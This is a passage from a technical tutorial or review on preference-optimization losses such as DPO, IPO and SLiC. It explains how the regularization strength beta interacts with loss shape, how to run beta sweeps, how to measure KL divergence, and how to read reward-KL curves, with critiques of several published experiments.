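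The hinge loss keeps to this ratio the longest because its average slope stays constant up to βρ = 1. The strong preference reaches that point first and stops. The weak one moves a quarter as fast, so it takes four times as many steps to get there. The hinge falls from 99.8 percent towards 82 percent only after the strong preference has stopped. A hinge run can therefore match DPO early on and fall behind it with more training.

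Zhang and Ranganath give another reason to stop early, which applies to all the offline losses. A lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate, because the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. A model can order those correctly while shifting probability towards bad answers outside the dataset. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate rather than by loss. A model chosen this way will usually not be at the minimum of its loss, so the calculations for exact minima describe it only loosely.

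### Finite data

The table also assumes that p can be estimated from the preference data. Azar and colleagues point out that a pair with a true preference of 0.8 may well look unanimous in a small sample. Three judgements will all favour the better answer 51 percent of the time. Preference datasets commonly have only one judgement per pair, so every pair looks unanimous.

A model that memorized such data would treat every preference as p = 1. The squared loss would then aim for the same margin on every pair, and so would behave like the hinge. The rows of the table become relevant only if the model generalizes, so that conflicting judgements on similar prompts average out to something like the true p. How far a language model does this depends on its size, its data and the length of training, none of which beta controls. (Wrong labels, as opposed to honest disagreement, raise separate issues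 that belong with the causes of remaining gaps.)

Azar and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why standard RLHF may overfit less than DPO. A reward model would need infinite rewards to fit unanimous pairs perfectly. In practice it underfits, and its finite rewards keep the language model closer to the reference. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this unintended regularization.

Training difficulties can also hide a difference between ideal models. Zhang and Ranganath tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, online with PPO. They rewarded answers either by the probability that a judge prefers them, which is IPO's aim, or by the log-odds, which is DPO's aim under Bradley-Terry. They ran four values of beta from 0.001 to 1 and measured the win rate against the starting model. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with rewards from a learned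 Bradley-Terry model, the best win rate was 70.5 percent for log-odds and 69.9 percent for probabilities. On the OpenAssistant dataset, log-odds reached 66.7 percent and probabilities 62.0 percent with the learned model, but when the true judge supplied the rewards, log-odds reached 53.7 percent and probabilities 66.7 percent.

Neither objective was consistently better. Final training loss predicted the win rate far better than the choice of objective or beta did. PPO is harder to train than an offline loss, so this evidence applies to offline losses only by analogy. In the comparison with DPO, the measured win rate matched the theoretical one under stronger regularization but fell below it under weaker regularization, so the theoretical calculations are probably most reliable for models that stay fairly close to the reference.

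### A limited model class

The calculations so far let the model set each margin independently, except that margins must add up. A real language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so raising one answer's probability changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest match to the true reward among those the model can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data. An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set it searches.

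In their example, DPO makes the best answer less likely even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number θ, which starts at 0, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore always lowers that of the second, which is the best one. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers, and people prefer the first. DPO raises θ to fit these comparisons, which lowers the probability of the second answer.

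If only those comparisons counted, DPO at beta = 10 would settle at θ = 0.1. The probabilities would move from one third each to 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward would fall from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ and increase the reward. A larger beta makes DPO's changes smaller, but the average reward stays below its starting value at every finite beta.

Changing the loss doesn't help either. The slope of the average loss at θ = 0 is f′(0) times a quantity that depends only on the data, so every convex loss in the family moves θ in the same direction. In the example, that direction is wrong whenever n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃, where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between answers i and j. The choice between DPO, IPO and SLiC then affects only how far the model moves in the wrong direction. The example is artificial, with one parameter and very lopsided data,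 and it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in language models. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves a related result, that when a condition on the problem fails, the model RLHF aims for no longer minimizes the DPO loss.

As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which keeps the logistic function but adds an adjustable offset to each answer's score. A penalty restricts the offsets to the part of the reward that the model cannot express. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 percent with DPO, 31.7 percent with IPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6 percent, IPO 47.2 percent and AuxDPO 52.0 percent.

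The main text reports no sweep of beta for any method, so the gap of almost five points between DPO and IPO in the first test could be a difference of scale. The gap shrank to about half a point in the second test. AuxDPO's lead could have the same cause, but it was larger than the gap between DPO and IPO in both tests, which suggests that changes other than the choice of f may improve results.

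## Running a beta sweep and plotting reward against KL

A beta sweep trains the same model on the same preference pairs at several values of beta. For each saved model, the experimenter measures how good its answers are and how far it has moved from the reference model, then plots one against the other. Two losses that differ only in scale trace the same curve but reach each point at different betas. A difference in loss shape can put one curve above the other. Tang and colleagues ran such a sweep for all six functions in their family. Their design is a good template, but some of its choices need changing.

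### Fixing the data, the judge and the reference model

All runs should share the dataset, the judge and the reference model, so that only the loss and its settings vary. The judge is the hardest to supply, because a sweep produces hundreds of models and people cannot rate enough answers from each one to reveal differences of a few points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this problem in online RLHF by replacing people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold judge labelled the pairs used to train smaller reward models, and later scored the answers of language models trained against them. Because the same judge supplied the labels and the final scores, a fall in quality had to come from imperfect learning and not from a change of rater.

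Tang and colleagues applied this design to offline losses. They started from the TL;DR data, in which people had chosen between pairs of summaries, and trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. They then relabelled the dataset with the judge and used the new labels to train models with all six losses. Without the relabelling, a model could score lower as it fitted the human labels more closely, simply because those labels differed from the judge's.

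A preference model compares two answers instead of scoring one, so each trained model needs an opponent. Tang and colleagues trained a "golden policy" as the opponent, using an online version of IPO in which the gold judge picked the winners. They measured the quality of every model in the sweep by its win rate against this policy. Any fixed opponent would put the models on one scale, but if it is too weak, the win rates all fall near 100 percent and the models are hard to tell apart.

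Preference models tend to favour one position, such as the first answer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of judge on four tasks in a follow-up, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Online training exploited this bias even though they had shuffled the order of answers when training the judge. To counter this, they ran the judge on both orders and used the sign of the difference to choose the preferred answer.

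Under this rule, the same pair always has the same winner. Gao and colleagues similarly always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. Such hard labels contain no disagreement about any pair (the p = 1 case), so a sweep that uses only hard labels does not test how the losses treat preferences of different strengths. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as judge and ran their experiments both with hard labels and with labels drawn at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of their 300,000 labels. They optimized against reward models and did not compare margin losses, but a beta sweep could also use both kinds of label.

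The reference model must be the same in every run because KL divergences from different references are not comparable. In the follow-up, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their reference model on both answers in every pair, not just the preferred one, so that it could already produce a wide range of reasonable answers.

### Choosing betas, learning rates and checkpoints

The beta grid has to be wide enough that each loss peaks inside it. Tang and colleagues covered four orders of magnitude, from 0.01 to 100. With the logistic loss at beta = 0.01, the model easily reached a large KL divergence and its win rate fell. At beta = 100, it stayed so close to the reference model that it had trouble reaching the best win rate. The best setting lies between these two values. If a loss does best at the smallest or largest beta in its grid, the grid needs extending, because the true peak may lie outside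 it.

The earlier conversion rules give a starting point for each loss, but the grid should extend at least a factor of ten beyond it on either side. On a grid in powers of ten, a best value of 10 could mean a peak anywhere from 3 to 30, so a second, finer pass around each loss's peak is worthwhile.

Beta conventions can differ even between two papers by the same research group. The IPO loss in the follow-up has a target margin of β/2, although the text describes a larger beta as stronger regularization. The general formula in the appendix implies a target of 1/(2β), which agrees with that description, so the β/2 is probably a misprint. If so, the follow-up's default of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 in the six-loss study.

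Learning rate belongs in the sweep because it also determines how far a run moves from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues used two constant rates, 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the follow-up, they ran offline IPO with 18 settings, combining three rates, three betas and two training lengths. This was meant to cover a wider range of KL divergence and find the best win rate at each level. With only one rate, a loss whose gradients suit that rate would have an advantage unrelated to its shape.

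Each run should also save models along the way. Tang and colleagues evaluated theirs every 2,000 steps up to 20,000, which gives ten models per run. With five betas and two learning rates, this would yield 100 models for each loss and 600 for all six, from only 60 training runs. Evaluating the saved models shows the effect of stopping earlier, so training time needs no separate sweep. Gao and colleagues provide some support for treating beta and training time as interchangeable. In their online RLHF runs, a stronger KL penalty left the curve of gold reward against KL unchanged and only made the run settle earlier on it, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on other settings.

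Even spacing has a weakness at small betas, where a model may pass its best point before the first checkpoint. Tang and colleagues evaluated every 200 steps during the first 2,000 when they tracked how the regularization behaves, and the same spacing would suit the win rates. (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also kept intermediate checkpoints in a sweep of seven betas, three losses and three model sizes.)

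### Measuring KL on the model's own answers

Measuring the KL divergence requires generating answers, because it is an average over answers that the trained model writes. In the follow-up, Tang and colleagues drew 256 prompts and had the model write one answer to each. At every token of an answer, the trained model and the reference model each assign a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. The KL divergence between these two distributions is a finite sum, so a program can compute it exactly. The estimate is the sum of these values over the tokens of an answer, averaged over the 256 prompts.

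A simpler estimate uses only the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) of each sampled answer. It is correct on average but usually noisier, because the log-ratio of a single answer can be negative, whereas each term in the token-by-token sum is zero or more. In both estimates, the trained model's probability belongs in the numerator. The formula in the follow-up has it in the denominator, which would give a negative result.

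The KL estimate is summed over the answer, so it grows with answer length. A KL divergence of 10 is a much larger change per token for a 40-token summary than for a 400-token chat reply, so the best KL on one task should not serve as a target on another.

Swapping the two models gives the KL divergence of the reference from the trained model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that this version needs only answers from the reference model, which an experimenter can generate once and reuse. It takes less compute but measures a different quantity, which can stay moderate even when the trained model often produces an answer that the reference model would almost never give. The KL penalty in RLHF should prevent that kind of drift.

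### Why the loss does not control KL directly

The margins that training computes on the dataset are not a reliable measure of how far the model has moved, because a margin loss restrains the model only on the answers in the dataset. Near the reference model, the regularizing part of the loss is its curvature term, which is proportional to the average of ½ρ² over the preference pairs. Tang and colleagues call this average the μ-weighted squared loss, where μ is the distribution the dataset's answers came from. A plainer name for it is the dataset penalty.

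The dataset penalty and the KL divergence have closely related gradients. The gradient of the KL divergence is the average, over answers y from the trained model, of

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) · ∇ log π(y).

We can average the gradient of ½ρ² over pairs of independent answers from the trained model, holding the sampling fixed. Multiplying out ρ∇ρ gives four terms. The two cross terms vanish because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own answers, and the other two each equal the expression above, so the result is twice the gradient of the KL divergence. (Tang and colleagues drop the factor of two and state that the gradients are equal, but this does not affect their argument.) A KL penalty therefore pushes in the same direction as a squared-margin penalty on answers sampled from the current model, while an offline loss applies the squared-margin penalty to answers collected beforehand.

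The dataset penalty can be zero even when the KL divergence is large. Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset compares only A with B. If the trained model gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, A and B have lost the same amount of log-probability, so their margin and the dataset penalty are both zero. The KL divergence is 0.1 · ln(1/9) + 0.9 · ln 9 ≈ 1.76. The model now produces C 90% of the time, although the dataset has no information about C's quality.

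Real training runs show signs of this pattern. In the follow-up, Tang and colleagues found that the log-probability of the dataset's preferred answers fell below its starting value in every experiment, most steeply in the offline ones. The offline models still learned to order the dataset's pairs correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time, largely by lowering the probability of the rejected answers more than that of the preferred ones. The lost probability had to go to answers outside the dataset. Ordering accuracy correlated little with win rate, so it cannot replace judging newly generated answers when choosing beta.

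Tang and colleagues also built a one-dimensional example in which minimizing the dataset penalty can fail to bring the model back to the reference distribution. The reference distribution has three peaks, the data come from three narrower peaks at random positions, and the trained model is the reference distribution shifted sideways by c. Both the KL divergence and the dataset penalty are zero at c = 0, but the dataset penalty has other local minima, some at values of c far from zero, and gradient descent can get stuck in one of them depending on where it starts. Training starts at the reference model, where the two quantities are closely related, so the example applies to runs that have already moved far from it.

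Song and colleagues prove the stronger result that a model trained with an offline loss can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference if the dataset's answers cover too little of what the model could say. In practice, a language model gives every possible answer some small probability, so the divergence will be large rather than infinite. To limit it, they added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh answers from the model, which need no preference labels. On TL;DR, this method had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO and a lower KL divergence, which suggests that the missing control over KL hurts results.

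Tang and colleagues measured the gap between the dataset penalty and the KL divergence by recording both during training on the summarization task. With the squared loss and a large beta, the penalty stayed low and the KL divergence roughly tracked it. With a small beta, the penalty grew quickly and the KL divergence tracked it only loosely. When they pooled the betas, all six losses showed similar patterns, though KL varied slightly more with the logistic loss.

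In the region where the dataset penalty and the KL divergence moved together, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Both grew about a hundredfold, although Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is right in absolute terms. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, the KL divergence was about ten times the penalty. For small movements, and with pairs drawn from the model itself, it would be about half the penalty. The models had therefore probably moved much further on the answers they wrote than on the answers in the dataset. Two runs with the same average margin can then have quite different KL divergences, so a fair comparison has to measure KL for every saved model.

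### Plotting the results and comparing losses

Each saved model is one point, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and win rate on the vertical axis. Colouring the points by loss makes it possible to compare the losses. A second plot, showing a single loss with its points coloured by beta, is useful for checking that the grid covers both the rise and the fall in win rate.

A plain KL axis squeezes the rising part of the curve into a corner, and a square-root axis spreads it out. Gao and colleagues used d = √KL for their online runs and found that gold reward followed

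R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

with constants a and b fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the reward is b · d. Where this form fits, it gives a peak that depends on all the points and not on whichever model happened to score highest. They caution that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0.

Comparing two losses at equal KL shows which one improves the answers more for the same movement away from the reference model. This matters when that movement has drawbacks the judge does not measure, such as less varied answers. Comparing them at their peaks shows which one produces the best model. That matters more to someone who only wants to deploy the model. The two comparisons can disagree, since one loss might be better at low KL even if both reach the same maximum reward at higher KL.

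Equal KL doesn't always mean equal optimization. Gao and colleagues found that, for comparable changes in reward, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized, since a model can change in ways that raise KL without affecting the reward. The problem is probably smaller for margin losses that share a dataset, an optimizer and a training procedure, but it is a reason to report the peaks as well.

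### What the six-loss sweep found

For all six losses that Tang and colleagues tested, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The peaks were similar in height and occurred at similar KL divergences, but at different betas. The best beta was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly about 10 for the others. The exponential loss seemed to peak slightly higher than the rest, but Tang and colleagues note that the difference may not be statistically significant.

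The same beta also restrained some losses more than others. At small betas, the median KL divergence during training was nearly the same for all six. At large betas, it was lowest for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher for the hinge, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. Comparing the losses at one large beta would therefore have confounded the effect of the loss with distance from the reference model.

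This is good evidence that tuning beta removes most of the difference between these losses on this task, but its precision is limited. Tang and colleagues measured each win rate on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the true rate is near one half. They reported no significance test or confidence interval, so "similar" means that the clouds appear to overlap. Pooling the points from all betas, learning rates and checkpoints makes the overlap easier to see but hides how easily each loss reaches its peak, because a loss that does well only in a narrow range of settings could produce much the same cloud as one that does well almost everywhere. The prompts also came from the training set, so the experiment did not test how the losses generalize to new prompts.

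Tang and colleagues measured the best win rate at each beta as the 90th percentile over the models saved during training, which protects against a single lucky evaluation. With ten checkpoints at each of two learning rates, this falls between the second and third highest of twenty values. A run that passes quickly through its peak therefore gets a lower score than one that stays there, even if both reach the same maximum. Small betas make a model pass through its peak faster, so the measure probably favours larger betas. This may explain an inconsistency in the paper. Tang and colleagues judged a beta of about 1 to be best from the plot of the logistic loss with points coloured by beta, but from the plot of 90th percentiles they put the best beta at about 10 for most losses other than the two quadratic ones.

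The models were small, but the paper gives inconsistent sizes. One part of the appendix lists the "large" model at 700 million parameters, and another lists it at 110 million. The follow-up gives 770 million for the model of the same name, which suggests that the 110 million is an error. The paper also reports 20,000 training steps in the main text but 200,000 in one passage of the appendix. The larger figure is probably an error, since the same appendix later mentions a total of 20,000. Neither discrepancy favours one loss over another, but both make the experiment harder to repeat.

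### Testing the curvature rule

The curvature rule predicts that if the squared loss does best at beta = 1, the truncated quadratic and exponential losses should also do best at 1, and the logistic and Savage losses at 2. The sweep results matched this prediction for the two quadratic losses but not for the exponential loss, which behaved like the logistic loss in both its best beta and its KL divergence.

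The rule describes margins near zero, but the exponential and squared losses behave differently as margins grow. At βρ = 1, the squared loss has zero gradient, while the exponential loss still has 37 percent of its initial gradient. One alternative to curvature is the value of βρ at which each loss's gradient has fallen to a tenth of its initial size. The last column of the table gives this value, calculated from the formulas.

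| Function | Best beta by the curvature rule, if squared is at 1 | Best beta found | KL found at large beta | βρ where the push has fallen to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | about 1 | lowest | 0.9 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | about 1 | lowest | 0.9 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | no prediction | about 10 | middle | 1.0 |
| Savage | 2 | about 10 | highest | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 1 | about 10 | highest | 2.3 |
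| Logistic (DPO) | 2 | about 10 | highest | 2.9 |

In the last column, the exponential loss groups with the logistic and Savage losses, as it did in the sweep. By this measure, the best beta for these three should be two to three times that of the squared loss. The observed ratio was about ten, but on a grid in powers of ten, a true ratio of three could appear as either one or ten. The hinge loss remains a partial exception, since its push ends at almost the same point as that of the squared loss, yet its best beta was higher and its KL divergence larger. One likely reason is that its push is constant, which moves the model further in the same number of steps.

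The truncated quadratic loss differs from the squared loss only in not pulling overshooting pairs back. The two had the same best beta and similar KL divergence, so the pull-back seems to matter little here. The regularization comes mainly from the push fading to zero at a moderate margin. The curvature rule is therefore safe for setting up a grid when switching between the two quadratic losses, but losses that never stop pushing probably need larger betas than it suggests.

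### Human labels and a different judge

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original TL;DR data with the human labels. This time the judge was PaLM-2, a Google language model prompted to pick the better of two summaries. They scored each model by its win rate against the supervised fine-tuned reference model on 2,000 examples. The best beta lay between 0.1 and 1 for nearly every loss, and the peak win rates were again similar. Win rates dropped faster once beta became too large. Some drop is unavoidable, because a very large beta keeps the model almost identical to the reference model, so its win rate is close to one half.

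For most losses, the best beta was thus about ten times smaller than in the gold-judge experiment, although both used the same summarization task. Tang and colleagues do not explain the shift, but the labels may be responsible. If the gold judge gave hard labels, the logistic loss needed a large beta to keep its margins small, whereas disagreement among human raters limits them on its own. The judge and the opponent also changed between the two experiments, and either change could have shifted the best beta.

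The best beta depends on the whole setup, including the amount of data, and not just on the loss. Aouad and colleagues show that, for optimization against a reward model, the useful KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data would add about 6 to it. If offline losses behave similarly, a beta tuned on a small sample of the data will be somewhat too large for the full dataset.

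Tang and colleagues also compared the six losses head to head, using PaLM-2 to judge every pairing. All models used beta = 0.1, where every loss did reasonably well against the reference model, and the losses mostly performed about equally. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because at so small a beta the six losses amount to almost the same training procedure. In the gold-judge experiment, they hardly differed in KL at small betas. Comparing them head to head, each at its own best beta, would have been a harder test.

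Both experiments used a single task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. The follow-up extended the gold-judge design to chat conversations and to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the win rate of the offline models rose and then fell as KL increased on all four tasks. But Tang and colleagues trained only one margin loss there, IPO, and based their claim that other losses would behave similarly on the original summarization sweep.

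## Reading the plot when one loss looks better

On a plot of win rate against KL divergence, one loss can look better than another for two reasons. It may reach a lower KL at the same beta. Readers often mistake this for a better loss, but it is a difference of scale that tuning beta removes. Or it may have a higher win rate at the same KL, a gap that tuning beta cannot remove.

An invented example shows how large the confusion can be. Suppose DPO and IPO have the same reward-KL curve, which follows the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their online runs and peaks at a win rate of 60 percent when the KL divergence is 9. Suppose also that IPO's KL divergence is a quarter of DPO's at every beta.

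| Beta | KL with DPO | Win rate with DPO | KL with IPO | Win rate with IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 56% | 1 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 57% | 4 | 56% |
| 0.02 | 36 | 37% | 9 | 60% |

All six points lie on one curve when win rate is plotted against KL, and the two losses have the same win rate at a KL of 4. A plot against beta makes IPO look resistant to over-optimization, because it leads by 23 points at beta = 0.02 and its win rate never falls. But none of the IPO runs went past the peak, and a run at a smaller beta would show the decline.

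Beta is also a poor horizontal axis because lowering it shrinks DPO's gradient at the start of training but enlarges that of IPO in its original form, as the slopes listed in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) show.

The following patterns cover most of what a reader will meet on a reward-KL plot.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Run to add |
|---|---|---|
| Points on one curve, with one loss further left | Difference of scale | Smaller betas for that loss |
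| One loss never declines, and its points end before the other's peak | Undecided | Smaller betas, until its KL passes that peak |
| One loss never declines, though its points go well past the other's peak | Real difference in over-optimization | Repeats with new random seeds |
| One curve higher wherever the KL ranges overlap | Real difference in quality | Repeats, with more prompts |
| Curves that cross | The better loss depends on how much KL is acceptable | More points near the intended KL |

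### DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven betas

In their 2024 study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues reported a difference of this kind between real losses. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit TL;DR summaries. They then trained each model with DPO, IPO and the hinge on β · ρ, which they call SLiC, at seven betas, for a total of 63 runs. Every run made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128 (about 720 steps), with the same optimizer and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

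They measured KL divergence and win rate on 256 held-out prompts, for the final models and for four checkpoints within the epoch. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, compared each model's summary with the one in the dataset, in random order. Evaluating on held-out prompts is better than using training prompts, as the six-loss sweep by Tang and colleagues did, but using a single learning rate is a weakness compared with that sweep.

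For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. At the same settings, the 1B models reached much higher KL and had lower win rates than the larger models, and their win rates began to fall almost at once, whichever loss they used. The 6.9B models were less prone to this decline.

DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally reached a lower KL at the same beta and seemed to over-optimize less. At 6.9B, it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to Azar and colleagues' argument that the logistic loss does not effectively limit KL. Their results partly contradict that argument, because beta clearly affected the final KL under every loss, including DPO.

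Runs with small betas, and so wide KL budgets, did best after about 25 percent of the epoch, and their win rates then fell while KL kept growing. (An appendix caption links the early peak to low KL budgets instead. This is probably a mistake, since weakly regularized runs move away from the reference model fastest.) A quarter of the epoch is only about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The checkpoints were evenly spaced, with none before about a fifth of the epoch, so a small-beta run may have peaked earlier and higher than the checkpoints show. That would understate the best results of whichever loss moves away from the reference model fastest at a given beta.

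### The fitted curve and what it implies

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for online RLHF, R(d) = d · (a − b · log d) with d = √KL, using GPT-4 win rate in place of gold reward. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The fit is therefore good evidence for plotting against √KL but weak evidence for this particular formula. The formula also gives zero at d = 0, which suits a reward measured as a gain over the starting model but not a win rate, because the reference model already wins some comparisons against the dataset's summaries.

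The square root has a theoretical basis. Aouad and colleagues prove that if answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, no policy trained on preference data can gain more than σ · √(2 · KL) over the reference model. This ceiling is a straight line on a √KL axis and is the same for every loss. In that setting, two losses at equal KL can differ only in how far below the ceiling they fall.

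The formula also shows how far past the peak a sweep must go before a decline becomes visible. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the reward as a share of its maximum is x · (1 − log x), whatever a and b are. A model with a quarter of the best KL (x = 0.5) still gets 85 percent of the maximum, and one with four times the best KL gets 61 percent. The curve is flat near its peak, so a model has to reach about 1.8 times the best KL to lose 5 percent of the maximum. If the peak win rate is 60 percent, that loss is 3 points, which is one standard error with 256 prompts. A sweep that stops at 1.5 times the best KL can therefore look free of over-optimization when it is not.

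### Is IPO's advantage one of scale or of shape?

IPO's better behaviour would reflect a difference in the shape of its curve if its points extended well past the KL at which DPO and SLiC decline, and its win rate held up there. Rafailov and colleagues do not compare the losses at matched KL, so the claim depends on where IPO's rightmost points fall relative to the other losses' peaks. Several things suggest that the grid did not extend far enough to test this.

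One loss may look better because all three were run with the same seven betas. The curvature rule and the best betas in Tang and colleagues' sweep both imply that IPO regularizes a model more strongly than DPO does at the same beta, so using the same betas should put IPO's points further left. They would be even further left if the code used the original IPO formula with beta in place of τ.

IPO also declined where its KL was high. The 1B models over-optimized almost immediately under all three losses, so the squared loss does not prevent the decline in general. At 6.9B, IPO barely declined, but it also controlled KL much better. The invented example also shows low KL and no visible decline together, even though its curves are identical.

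A small experiment in the same paper supports this. Rafailov and colleagues built a tree in which a model picks one of three actions at each step, much as a language model picks tokens. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three paths through the tree, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. With each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, and at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the network moved a substantial share of its probability onto paths outside the data. This happens because a margin loss does not constrain answers outside the data, whatever function f is.

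The argument that the loss's shape matters is that IPO has a fixed target margin, and Rafailov and colleagues note that fixed margins gave more stable methods in earlier work on imitation learning and on reinforcement learning from preferences. But a fixed target only helps once the model reaches it. At beta = 0.01 the target is 100, and a run of 720 steps at a low learning rate may well end before most pairs get there. In the idealized cases calculated earlier, the exact minima of the squared and logistic losses also give rewards within 3 percent of each other at equal KL, and a difference that small would be undetectable with 256 prompts.

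IPO's advantage in this sweep is probably mostly a matter of scale. To test this, an experimenter could rerun IPO at 6.9B with betas ten and a hundred times smaller, until its KL is at least twice the value where DPO's win rate peaks. If IPO's win rate still doesn't fall, the shape of its loss does protect against over-optimization. The appendix has no second test of IPO. Its sweep of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data covers only DPO and SLiC, whose win rates again rose and then fell.

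Someone who cannot sweep the regularization strength may still prefer a loss that keeps the model closer to the reference model at the usual default. But a DPO user can get the same effect by raising beta.

### Later reward-KL curves

Some later methods change beta during training, which makes a comparison at equal beta nearly meaningless. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced ε-DPO, which adjusts beta separately for each preference pair. At every step, it estimates the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities in models trained at a slightly smaller and a slightly larger beta. This takes little extra compute because it extrapolates from the outputs of the current model and the reference model. If either change in beta would widen the gap, the pair's beta moves in that direction. The average beta over the batch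 becomes the starting beta for the next step.

With their setting of ε = 0.01, beta can change by about 1 percent per step. If every pair pushed it down, it would halve in about 70 steps, so the starting beta of an ε-DPO run is a poor guide to the final one. Lee and colleagues therefore compared methods by KL. They trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's data with DPO, ε-DPO and two versions of TR-DPO, which moves the reference model during training. They used betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and held the other common settings fixed. PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, compared the outputs with the preferred answers in the test data.

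Both versions of TR-DPO used more KL than DPO and ε-DPO and did not match ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. ε-DPO also had a better best result than DPO. These results compare the heights of the curves of win rate against KL, which is where a real difference between methods would appear. The evidence is thin, though, because each method was run with only four betas and one learning rate. All four methods use the logistic function, so the experiment does not test loss shape, but it suggests that how regularization varies between pairs, or over the course of training, may matter at equal KL.

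The same paper has an example of movement along a curve. When Lee and colleagues raised ε on Llama 3 8B, KL and the win rate on a chat benchmark both rose faster during training. A larger ε would look better to someone who compared the models halfway through training, even if both settings followed the same curve.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect DPO and IPO to decline at similar KL. Every smooth margin loss contains the dataset penalty, and the loss function f and regularization strength beta set only its weight. When the pairs come from the reference model, this penalty restrains the model on answers that the reference model would give. However, it also lowers the probability of both answers in each pair, and this effect grows as the model moves away from the reference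 model.

The experiment used a problem with four possible answers and betas from 0.05 to 1. At strong regularization, the gradient of the dataset penalty pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. At small betas the agreement fell quickly and could become negative, so that the penalty pushed the model away from the reference. Switching from DPO to IPO changes the beta at which this begins but does not remove the problem.

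Nguyen and colleagues leave f unchanged but weight each pair by how much more likely its two answers are under the current model than under the reference, with a cap on the weight. (The abstract describes a maximum, but the printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, which would set a minimum.) They report less over-optimization than with the ordinary losses, especially when regularization is weak.

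### Likelihood instead of KL

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They tried six values of each method's own parameter and trained for at most one epoch, on UltraFeedback and on a private preference dataset. A reward model scored answers to 433 prompts against those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models. The horizontal axis of their main plot shows the average log-likelihood per token of the preferred validation answers, not KL.

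Win probability again rose and then fell as likelihood increased, and the best models had likelihoods in the middle of the range. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fitted the points with about 25 percent less error than a straight line. Very large gaps between the preferred and rejected answers often accompanied worse results, particularly for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. Adding a term to DPO that rewards the likelihood of preferred answers did little when that likelihood stayed the same, and a higher likelihood could still make results worse, so the term is in effect another way to move along the curve.

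The hinge models failed in a different way. Under DPO and IPO, the spread of probability among the ten most likely next tokens grew and later shrank, often around when quality began to fall. With the hinge loss, the spread kept growing while the ten tokens' total probability fell, which makes the output more random. The study can't show that the shape of the loss caused this difference, because the hinge setup also differed in other ways. It follows the 2023 SLiC-HF method and acts on raw log-probabilities, which Shi and colleagues averaged over tokens for the hinge but summed for DPO and IPO. It also has a separate term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer more likely than the reference model does, and the six settings varied the weight of that term instead of a beta.

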